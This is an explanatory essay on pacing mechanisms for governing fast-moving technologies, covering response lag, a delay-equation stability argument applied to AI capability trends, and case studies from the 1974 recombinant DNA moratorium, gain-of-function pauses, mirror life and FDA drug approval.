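# Pacing mechanisms: slowing fast technologies enough to govern them

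## Why fast technologies outrun their rules, and what slowing them can do

A pacing mechanism is any rule or practice that slows a technology's development, release or spread so that oversight can keep up. Biologists adopted one in 1974, when they held off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together in a laboratory from different organisms. Drug regulators require companies to test a new medicine on a small group before testing it on thousands. Stock exchanges have automatic trading halts. In late 2026 AI companies and legislators were debating waiting periods for the most capable AI models.

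These measures address what legal scholars call the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law and oversight meant to govern it. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, the law professor Gary Marchant warned against writing twenty-year statutes for technologies that nobody yet understands, because the statutes would be obsolete in six months.

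In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) collected evidence that oversight was falling behind technology. Computing power and the speed of reading and writing DNA had grown exponentially for years, with each year's gain larger than the last. Meanwhile, by Marchant's account, legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower. One of his examples is American ozone law. Congress tied the clean-up duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Ozone science was not advancing especially fast, but the law still went out of date because it rested on what Marchant calls a "static rather than a dynamic view of society and technology". The same mistake does more harm when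 the technology changes faster.

In his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, Larry Downes stated as a law that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. He mostly welcomed this mismatch, but Marchant and colleagues did not, and one of their reasons goes back to David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

Collingridge described a dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot yet foresee the harm. By the time the harm is plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. Economists and historians call this later condition lock-in. For example, a company that rushes a bare first version of its software to market often finds that security and privacy flaws are hard to repair once customers have built on top of it.

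In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as partly a problem of speed, and argues that faster computing makes it worse because people lose control of what they cannot track. Nobody can decide rationally faster than the relevant information arrives, and information about how a technology behaves among people arrives at the pace of human life, however quickly engineers produce the next version. On this reading, slowing a technology helps by lengthening the period in which people know something about the harm and can still act on it.

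Marchant names two remedies, slowing the technology and speeding up governance. Most of the tools that Marchant and colleagues propose are meant to speed up governance. They include laws that expire unless the legislature renews them, specialised courts, broad principles in place of detailed rules, and agencies that revise their policies as results come in. Several of the tools have limits. For instance, "direct final" rulemaking lets a US agency skip the usual round of public comment, but the agency must withdraw the rule if it receives a single adverse comment, so the procedure suits little beyond minor changes of wording. Expiring laws are supposed to make legislatures reconsider them, but legislatures often renew them without review. The case for slowing the technology starts from limits like these, though many writers on technology policy hold that slowing rarely works and that societies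 adapt well enough without it.

### Response lag

How much governance needs to speed up, or technology to slow down, depends on the response lag, the time from the appearance of a harm or new capability to a correction that takes effect. That includes the time needed to notice the change, decide what to do and act. Sandberg says that any organisation will probably fail to deal with a challenge if its leadership takes longer to "notice, understand and react" than the challenge takes to evolve. In his example, an empire is in trouble if rebels in a province can raise an army before the capital's troops arrive. Letting local governors respond on their own authority is one way to reduce the delay caused by distance.

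Problems take time to notice even when everyone is looking for them. The time testers need to find a software fault is roughly proportional to the average interval between failures, so a fault that appears once a year may take a year to find. More testers can shorten the wait, but they help less when the fault appears only in interactions with users, because the wait then depends on how quickly those interactions happen.

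Deciding is the best-measured part of the lag. A US agency making a rule normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them in a final text and defends that text in court if sued. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration took more than seven years on average to develop and issue a workplace safety or health standard between 1981 and 2010. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. Workplace standards face demanding legal tests, so other agencies may well be faster. But the average leaves out the years before a hazard is recognised and most of the third part of the lag, acting, in which employers buy equipment, retrain staff and wait for an inspection that may not happen.

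Shortening one part of the delay does little if another part is much longer. Detecting a new hazard within an hour barely reduces the total delay if the rule to address it takes seven years.

### How far a technology moves during the lag

Suppose a growing quantity has doubling time d and the response lag is L. The quantity doubles L/d times before the correction takes effect, so it multiplies by 2^(L/d).

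For AI, the most widely discussed doubling time comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its measure is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced. They timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, largely in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. (The hour is the person's. The model itself may need more time or less.)

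The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). The pace has since picked up, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

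Suppose that a correction takes 18 months, which is close to the quickest of the workplace standards. At 3.6 months per doubling, the quantity doubles five times during the lag and grows 32-fold. A rule written for models with a one-hour horizon would take effect when models had a 32-hour horizon. If the doubling time were lengthened to nine months, the quantity would double only twice and grow 4-fold. If instead the technology kept its pace and governments halved the lag to nine months, the quantity would grow about 5.7-fold.

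That comparison slightly favors slowing the technology, because it lengthens the doubling time by a factor of 2.5 but cuts the governance lag by a factor of only 2. Equal factors would give equal results, since only the ratio of lag to doubling time, L/d, matters. The arithmetic therefore gives no reason to prefer either remedy, and the choice depends on which one people can bring about and what they would have to give up to do so.

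The calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast. Using the seven-year average for L gives a factor of more than ten million, which is not credible. Even over 18 months, the result is sensitive to the doubling time, d. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. That is reassuring about the trend, but because d is in an exponent, making it 10 per cent longer or shorter would change the 32-fold figure to 23-fold or 47-fold. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would be about 6-fold.

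Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models are now well past the 30-minute mark, so the finding applies mostly to the early part of the trend. Still, it is a reason not to read a 32-fold increase in the time horizon as 32 times the capability, let alone 32 times the danger.

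A more damaging objection is that test results may overstate how well AI does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. A regulator concerned with what AI does in ordinary workplaces should probably use a doubling time longer than 3.6 months, though there is less reason to do so for well-specified software tasks, which include some kinds of hacking.

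### Why a stronger correction cannot make up for a late one

The correction described so far is a single event, but oversight is usually continuous. People watch, adjust and watch again, and their information is always somewhat old. Sandberg compares this to steering a boat. A helmsman who reacts too slowly oversteers, and the boat sways back and forth.

A one-line equation is enough to show the effect:

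x′(t) = r·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

Here x is the distance between the current state and the one the overseers want. Without intervention, x grows at rate r. The overseers push back with strength k, in proportion to the value of x they saw a time τ ago. The system is stable if a disturbance eventually dies away.

Without any delay, a correction only has to be stronger than the growth, with k larger than r. With a delay this is no longer sufficient. The exact condition goes back to a theorem that Hayes published in 1950, which Bernard and Crauste (2014), in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, restate. In the symbols used here, x dies away only if k is larger than r and

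τ < arccos(r/k) / √(k² − r²)

Setting r/k = cos θ, with θ between 0 and π/2, turns the condition into rτ < θ·cot θ. *Stability region and critical delay* (Nishiguchi, 2021), which gives another proof of Hayes's result, relies on the same function. Since θ·cot θ stays below 1 throughout that range, rτ must be below 1, however strong the correction is.

Since r equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time, the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times, or 5.2 months for a doubling time of 3.6 months. An unchecked quantity grows by a factor of about 2.7 over that period. If overseers' information is older than this limit, they cannot bring x under control by responding more strongly.

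A stronger correction shortens the longest tolerable delay. The delay can approach 5.2 months only if the correction barely exceeds the growth, and a correction that weak takes a very long time to work. If k is twice r, the limit falls to 3.1 months, and if k is four times r, it falls to 1.8 months. Just past the limit, x swings above and below the target by ever larger amounts, much as a government might clamp down in response to an emergency that has already passed, then relax in response to a calm that has already ended. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) reports that kτ must stay below π/2, about 1.57, even when r is zero, so an excessive correction can destabilize a system that had no tendency to run away.

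The table puts the two calculations side by side and treats the response lag as the delay τ.

| Response lag | Doubling time | Growth during the lag | Longest delay that any correction can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 3.6 months | 32-fold | 5.2 months |
| 18 months | 9 months | 4-fold | 13.0 months |
| 9 months | 3.6 months | 5.7-fold | 5.2 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 2-fold | 13.0 months |

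The lag is shorter than the tolerable delay only in the last row. Slowing the technology to a nine-month doubling time greatly reduces the growth, but an 18-month lag is still too long. Halving the lag without slowing the technology also leaves it too long. Control becomes possible with both changes. If the lag stayed at 18 months, control would require a doubling time of at least 12.5 months.

This too is an illustration, because no regulator corrects in strict proportion to an old measurement and no technology grows at a constant rate forever. Regulators who forecast well can also act on an estimate of the present and avoid part of the delay. Some responses to a problem also come sooner than others. Bernard and Crauste proved that a mixture of prompt and slow responses is stable whenever a single response with the same average delay would be, and sometimes when it would not. In the equation,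 if a prompt response makes more than half of the correction and is strong enough, the rest can arrive after any delay without destabilizing the system. A quick, crude measure can therefore give regulators time to prepare a more careful one.

### Five ways to slow a technology

A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt to a defined activity, meant to be temporary. It stops that activity from growing, but work just outside the definition may continue, so the definition is worth arguing over.

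A waiting period is a fixed minimum time that must pass before the next step is allowed, such as thirty days between giving notice of a product and selling it. Its end is known from the start. If steps normally take longer than the minimum, the waiting period doesn't slow them, though it may still give outsiders time to examine the work.

Staged release means opening access in steps, with a check between one step and the next. Of the five mechanisms, it comes closest to answering Collingridge directly, because real use reveals harms that nobody foresaw while there are still few enough users for changes to be easy. Staged release differs from a gradual launch only if the check can actually stop the next step.

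A circuit breaker is an automatic halt triggered when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. Because people decide beforehand when to halt, the response can be nearly immediate, which makes it the kind of quick, crude measure that does well under the equation. Sandberg points out that the measured quantity has to cross the threshold in every case that calls for a halt and in no other. Otherwise the breaker either trips on false alarms or misses real trouble, and a breaker that misses real trouble may also give people a false sense of security.

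A cap limits a quantity or its rate of growth. The quantity might be the number of vehicles in a test fleet or the computing power a developer uses for one experiment. Unlike a halt, a cap allows the activity to continue. For it to work, somebody must count the quantity, and it must be one that developers cannot easily disguise or replace with another.

Actual schemes often combine several of these. To compare cases as different as gene splicing and share trading, it helps to ask four questions of each: what did the mechanism slow, what did people learn in the time gained, what was lost because of the delay, and how did the mechanism end?

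A pacing mechanism often slows less than its announcement suggests. A company that delays the release of an AI model may keep using it internally, and a country that halts a line of research may have no influence on laboratories abroad. Sandberg notes that when most of the reward goes to whoever is fastest, each competitor has reason to run faster than would otherwise be efficient, and teams racing to build a transformative AI system tend to skimp on safety work because it slows them down. A mechanism that binds one competitor may barely change the whole field's doubling time.

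Sandberg thinks a slower pace helps most with problems that people solve through experience, and may help less with problems that call for foresight or a new insight. If nobody uses a pause to run the experiments or build the missing tests, people learn nothing from it and face the same decision later.

Slowing a technology delays its benefits, so a patient may go without a drug, or a crash may happen that a better car would have avoided. Delay can also prolong a danger. Sandberg, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes risks that last as long as a situation does, such as the risk of nuclear war while the weapons exist, from risks that come with the transition from one situation to another. More time to prepare reduces the risk of the transition, but each extra year in a dangerous situation adds to the risk of staying there. A slowdown may also build up an overhang, a stock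 of unused resources or ideas that allows a sudden jump when the slowdown ends, so that some of the time gained is lost again.

How a pacing mechanism ends depends largely on its exit condition, which is the date, finding or decision that loosens or stops it. A date is easy to verify, but it arrives even if no one has learned anything from the delay. A finding, such as a passed safety test, ties the end to the purpose of the delay, but can lead to disputes over what counts as passing. A mechanism with neither tends to last as long as the people who imposed it have the authority and will to maintain it.

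## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and its gradual lifting

In the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues moved genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The genes were on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own chromosome, and they still worked in the new host. Biologists could now hope to copy genes from almost any species this way. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, and nobody knew what a foreign gene might do if it escaped.

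Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already faced a similar problem with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor worried that tumour genes from Berg's spliced DNA might get into *E. coli*. Berg had no plan to put them there, but he could not be certain his staff were safe, so he held off.

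After the tetracycline experiment, scientists at the 1973 Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and to publish the letter. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll signed it, and *Science* printed it on 21 September 1973. The letter spread quickly, and Kornberg (1974), a biochemist at Leicester, told Berg that it had impressed him enough to bring it to two British committees. The Academy asked Berg for advice, and in April 1974 he gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to draft an answer.

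### What the Berg letter asked for

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first was building new plasmids that might carry antibiotic resistance or toxin genes into bacterial strains that lacked them, or that combined resistances to useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

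The 1974 appeal was narrower than a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, though people often describe it as one. The signatories asked only that scientists "carefully weigh" plans to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, and left most other work alone. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their request might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

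The condition for ending the moratorium was loose. Scientists were to wait until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards and had reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". Two requests made the condition more definite. One was for an international meeting early in 1975, and the other was for a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, to test the hazards and write guidelines.

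### From a halt to conditions

The meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers chose mainly people who were doing or planning the research, along with experts on its risks. They drafted a statement at the end of the third day, and on the last day the participants argued over it section by section and voted by show of hands.

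Scientists ended the moratorium by replacing it with conditions on the research. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported the main agreement, that most of the work should proceed with containment matched to the estimated risk. Work with animal virus DNA could resume in better-protected laboratories, using weakened bacteria. The few experiments still off limits were those involving DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, or cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

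Biological containment, the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, made this possible. Participants at Asilomar spent free hours designing such strains. The organisers expected these strains to make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude", which better ventilation alone could hardly do.

The new NIH committee first met the day after Asilomar closed, but its guidelines took another sixteen months. Until then, scientists had the Asilomar statement as a provisional guide. NIH (1976) released the guidelines on 23 June and said they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced. In terms of the delay equation, the moratorium was the quick, crude response that came before the careful guidelines.

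### How the guidelines worked

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that every permitted experiment received two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

The laboratory ratings ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for procedures likely to throw droplets into the air. At P3 the room was kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so air flowed inwards. At P4 scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets, inside an isolated facility.

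The organism ratings, EK1 to EK3, applied to experiments in K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human bowel. EK1 meant standard K-12 with plasmids that could not transfer themselves to other bacteria. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria or the plasmids so that the inserted DNA survived outside the laboratory in no more than one in 100 million bacteria. They could, for instance, make the bacteria depend on a nutrient rare in nature. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals.

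Each kind of barrier provided protection if the other failed. If an accident in a P3 laboratory released 1,000 EK2 bacteria, at a survival rate of one in 100 million, the expected number of survivors would be 0.00001.

For a laboratory that wanted to isolate a chicken gene, for example, the simplest method was a "shotgun" experiment, which meant cutting up all the bird's DNA and inserting the unsorted pieces into bacteria. The guidelines required P3 with EK2 for this because some pieces might contain an unknown virus or a harmful gene. The scientists could drop one step on either scale if they first purified the piece they wanted, so that it made up at least 99 per cent of the DNA by weight, and had evidence that it carried no harmful genes. Alternatively, they could start with the shotgun experiment and pick out the bacterial colony that held the gene. Once they had studied that colony thoroughly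 and shown it to be free of harmful genes, they could continue at P2 with EK1.

| DNA inserted into *E. coli* K-12 | Required containment, 1976 |
|---|---|
| Unsorted pieces from adult primate tissue | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Unsorted pieces from a bird | P3 with EK2 |
| A purified, harmless piece from a bird | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 |
| A fully studied, harmless colony with bird DNA | P2 with EK1 |
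| Unsorted pieces from a harmless plant | P2 with EK1 |

By January 1977, nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so researchers could not yet use the EK3 option in the first row. Work on primate DNA had to wait for a place in one of the few P4 laboratories. The NIH had approved only a handful of EK2 systems by then.

Singer also records the principle that containment should start high and come down only when substantial evidence supported lowering it. The guidelines were to be reviewed at least once a year. Six kinds of work remained off limits, including any deliberate release of an engineered organism into the environment.

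### What the restricted years taught

The first large piece of evidence came a year after the guidelines, in June 1977, when specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The NIH did not relax the rules until 22 December 1978. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* lists the steps in between: a draft, a public meeting, further workshops on viruses and plant diseases, a second draft that filled 136 pages of the Federal Register, a mailing to more than 2,500 people, and another hearing. The response lag also applies to loosening a rule. Here it lasted 18 months, during which scientists worked under restrictions that the Falmouth experts thought largely unnecessary for K-12.

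Mark Israel, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH tested the fear about animal viruses directly by putting the whole genome of polyoma virus into weakened *E. coli* under P4 containment. Polyoma was suitable because it infects mice very easily and does not appear to infect people. The researchers gave mice the bacteria by mouth or by injection, then tested their blood for antibodies, a sign of infection. They found none, according to results published in early 1979. The purified plasmid carrying the viral genome did not infect mice either, unless the researchers first cut the viral DNA out of it. Injections did cause some infections when the carrier was a bacterial virus containing two copies of the polyoma genome end to end, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

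So in this case, putting a virus's DNA into bacteria made it much less dangerous, and any remaining risk was smaller than that of handling the natural virus. This was good evidence about one virus in a few carriers, but it could not show whether bacteria carrying a toxin gene would be safe. The Berg letter had asked the NIH committee to oversee a programme of such tests. The NIH did not propose a formal plan for one until April 1979, after the first major relaxation.

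The December 1978 revision lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the safest ones altogether. It also created a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose one, the public had at least 30 days to comment, and the committee voted in an open meeting. Talbot lists thirteen small revisions between April 1979 and August 1982, about one every three months. By the end, the guidelines exempted many more experiments and required less containment and fewer prior approvals for the rest.

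In 1983, Talbot concluded that scientists had overestimated the hazards at first. He was an NIH official defending the agency's record, but the evidence supported him. Thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant bacterial clones in over ten years, and no one had demonstrated any harm. This record is weaker evidence about the safety of the experiments that stayed forbidden, because few people, if any, had done them.

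The losses from the delay are harder to measure. The halt lasted seven months, and the guidelines then slowed some work, such as cloning primate genes, for longer. Still, in the same decade scientists used bacteria to produce human insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and companies obtained NIH approval to grow such bacteria in cultures of more than 10 litres. The delay probably did far more harm by taking up researchers' time than by depriving patients of medicines.

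### Why scientists complied

According to the National Library of Medicine's history, scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many had protested it. Universal compliance is hard to prove because no inspectors checked, but several circumstances made it likely.

Few laboratories could do the work. The Berg letter mentioned "several groups" that were planning it, and Cohen, Boyer and other leaders of the field signed the letter, so they were delaying their own work too. Biologists who complied were therefore not giving their best-equipped rivals a lead. The halt was also short, and everyone knew that a meeting would follow in February. Postponing an experiment until then was easier than giving it up indefinitely.

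The NIH also had financial leverage, because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. In 1974 this threat was only implied, since there were no rules to break. The guidelines introduced in 1976 were not law, but an agency could enforce them on any researcher it funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Campaigners for a moratorium on AI often cite the 1974 moratorium, but no single funder has comparable power over AI companies.

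The rules did not cover private companies. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, and more than 100 witnesses testified. Most of the debate was about how far to extend the rules, but none of the bills reached the floor of either chamber. Companies could comply voluntarily, and by 1983, 51 company safety committees were registered with the NIH.

### Who decided what to discuss

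In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the question. The members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed in February 1977.

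One member of that board, Sheldon Krimsky, became a leading critic of how scientists had handled the issue. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), he argued that the Asilomar organisers had reduced a broad public question to one of laboratory safety, which they were best placed to answer. Biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings dropped out of the discussion. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha renewed the charge in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay on gene editing. Hurlbut has also objected to the idea that law lags behind science, because it lets scientists define the problem and leaves everyone else to react. That objection applies to the pacing problem as a whole, since someone still has to choose which questions people consider during a pause.

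Berg answered that safety was the urgent matter in 1975 and that four days left no time for anything else. The record supports his point about time. Participants disputed even the safety recommendations line by line, and if they had also had to agree on human genetic engineering, the conference would very likely have ended without any agreement and with no clear way to lift the moratorium.

His defence is weaker for the years that followed. The NIH committee had no such deadline, and it began with scientists only. It added two non-scientists in 1976, but the rules did not require at least six of its 25 voting members to have backgrounds in law, ethics, public attitudes, the environment or health until late 1978. The lay people on the Cambridge board took about six months to reach conclusions close to the experts', which suggests that the NIH committee could have included lay people sooner.

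### The gain-of-function pause

Forty years after the Berg letter, American biologists faced another halt, this time imposed by the government, on gain-of-function research. In this debate, the term means experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. In 2011 two teams disclosed that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals. In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped funding new experiments that might do the same for influenza, SARS or MERS viruses, and asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily (U.S. government, 2014).

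The official text of the pause, quoted in Labroots' *Studies on Potential Pandemic Pathogens Put on Pause*, exempted tests of naturally occurring viruses unless scientists could reasonably expect the tests to make a virus more dangerous, so ordinary surveillance could continue. But researchers had to guess what an experiment would produce, and Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that many were unsure how to proceed. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of tighter rules, called the pause "really excellent news".

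The government used the time to have the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, weigh the risks and benefits. The NIH also commissioned a long quantitative assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In 2016 the board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, the 2014 pause was to last until the executive branch adopted a new policy. The White House expected that to take about a year, but it took more than three. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a review for proposals likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Unlike the scientists of 1974, who had a meeting scheduled, those of 2014 had to wait for officials to finish a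 policy, and nothing happened automatically if the officials were late.

A second halt began in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

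The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier policy on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for work that involves a pathogen with potentially serious consequences for society and is likely to produce one of seven outcomes, such as making the pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. An independent body is to review borderline projects, within 90 days where practicable. The 2025 suspension continues until that body exists and agencies have issued their own guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027. If agencies take all the time allowed, the suspension will have lasted at least 20 months. It will end once these steps are complete, even if no one has learned more about the risk.

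Lipsitch was much less pleased this time. The article on Huxiu quotes him warning that the policy could be too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported a broader objection from the American Society for Microbiology, which fears the bans will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

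The 1976 guidelines are still in use, in revised form. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed replacing the current version with a policy that would cover all research on biohazards, including unmodified pathogens, and would loosen the rules for low-risk work.

### Mirror life

The latest debate concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of life's molecules could come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it could therefore spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. They urged that nobody create one without strong evidence that it would be safe. Glickstein (2026)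 estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that the first mirror organism is 10 to 30 years away.

Asilomar is the obvious precedent for holding back work on mirror life, and scientists have used it deliberately. In February 2025 they put mirror life on the agenda of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at the same conference centre. As in 1974, researchers close to the work raised the alarm before any harm occurred and asked colleagues to avoid a defined class of experiments. Waiting also means giving up less now than it did then, because Cohen and Boyer's method already worked when Berg asked for a halt, whereas nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium.

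The solution that ended the 1974 moratorium may not be available for mirror organisms. Work resumed after Asilomar because scientists could weaken the bacteria and then test whether they stayed weak. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) warns against relying on engineered containment for mirror organisms, since a single failure might be irreversible. There is also no obvious equivalent of the polyoma experiment, in which researchers exposed a few mice to the feared agent and observed them. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, but testing a whole mirror bacterium would mean making one.

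The control so far is again through funding. A footnote in the July 2026 policy bars federal money for creating mirror organisms, but this does not affect privately funded and foreign laboratories. No government had passed a law against the research by September 2026, according to Huxiu, and some scientists considered a ban premature.

Most of the disagreement is about where research should stop. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that nearly everyone opposes creating mirror life. Mirror molecules, however, could make useful medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. One contested step is building a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. It would make those medicines much easier to produce but would also bring a mirror cell closer.

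## Drug approval: trial phases and review deadlines

Biologists slowed recombinant DNA research once, over a particular worry, but the United States routinely slows every new medicine. It has done this for so long that economists and political scientists have tried to measure the losses the delay causes. Drug approval is a form of staged release, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company give a drug to more people only as the evidence about it improves.

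### From the first volunteer to the pharmacy

After laboratory and animal tests, a company sends the FDA the results and a plan for the first trial in people. It then has to wait 30 days, the same length as the US review window for AI models. The trial can then start unless the FDA has objected and imposed a "clinical hold", which lasts until the company has dealt with the problem.

Trials normally run in three phases, each with more people than the last.

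| Stage | Typical number of people | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Safe doses, how the body processes the drug, very common side effects |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, the best dose, common short-term side effects |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Whether it beats a placebo or an existing treatment, less common side effects |
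| After approval | Thousands to millions of patients | Rare harms, slow harms, harms to kinds of patient the trials left out |

By the FDA's rough figures, about six in every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get past phase 3. About 70 per cent go on to phase 2, a third of those go on to phase 3, and a little over a quarter of those get past it.

A company with good phase 3 results applies for permission to sell the drug. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists review the data, and the agency either approves the drug or tells the company what is missing. Approved drugs can still have rare harms that the trials did not identify. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, but a single case rarely proves that the drug caused the harm.

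The painkiller Vioxx went through every stage. Its maker, Merck, applied to start human trials in December 1994. It applied for approval on 23 November 1998, after testing the drug on about 5,400 people. The FDA gave Vioxx a six-month priority review because it might cause less stomach bleeding than older painkillers. The agency approved it on 20 May 1999, three days before the deadline.

The trials done before the painkiller Vioxx was approved had not shown an increase in heart attacks, but a larger trial of about 8,000 patients did in 2000. In that trial, 0.4 per cent of patients taking Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 per cent of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen must be protecting the heart, and the Vioxx label did not carry a warning about this risk until April 2002. A later trial of 2,586 people compared Vioxx with a placebo, which could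 not have protected the heart, and found about twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those taking Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after some 20 million Americans had taken it.

Vioxx spent four years in trials, six months in review and more than five years on the market before Merck withdrew it. The first strong sign of harm came more than four years before the withdrawal. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes after approval, which shortens the delay between a sign of harm and the response.

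### What happens if the regulator does nothing

Companies could once sell a drug without the FDA's approval. Under a 1938 law, as Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a company submitted evidence that its drug was safe and could start selling it unless the FDA rejected the application within sixty days. The agency could extend its review to at most 180 days. It could not demand evidence that the drug worked, and no one in government supervised the tests on people.

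In September 1960 the William S. Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, thought the safety evidence was poor. Whenever the sixty-day review deadline approached, she told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which restarted the sixty days. In November 1961 doctors in West Germany linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide injured about 10,000 babies worldwide.

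The old law kept thalidomide off the American market only because one official, Kelsey, continued to find grounds to object. If she had been ill or overworked, or had given in to the company, thalidomide would have gone on sale by default. Seidman attributes this outcome to luck and to a degree of dedication that "any system would be unwise to assume as typical".

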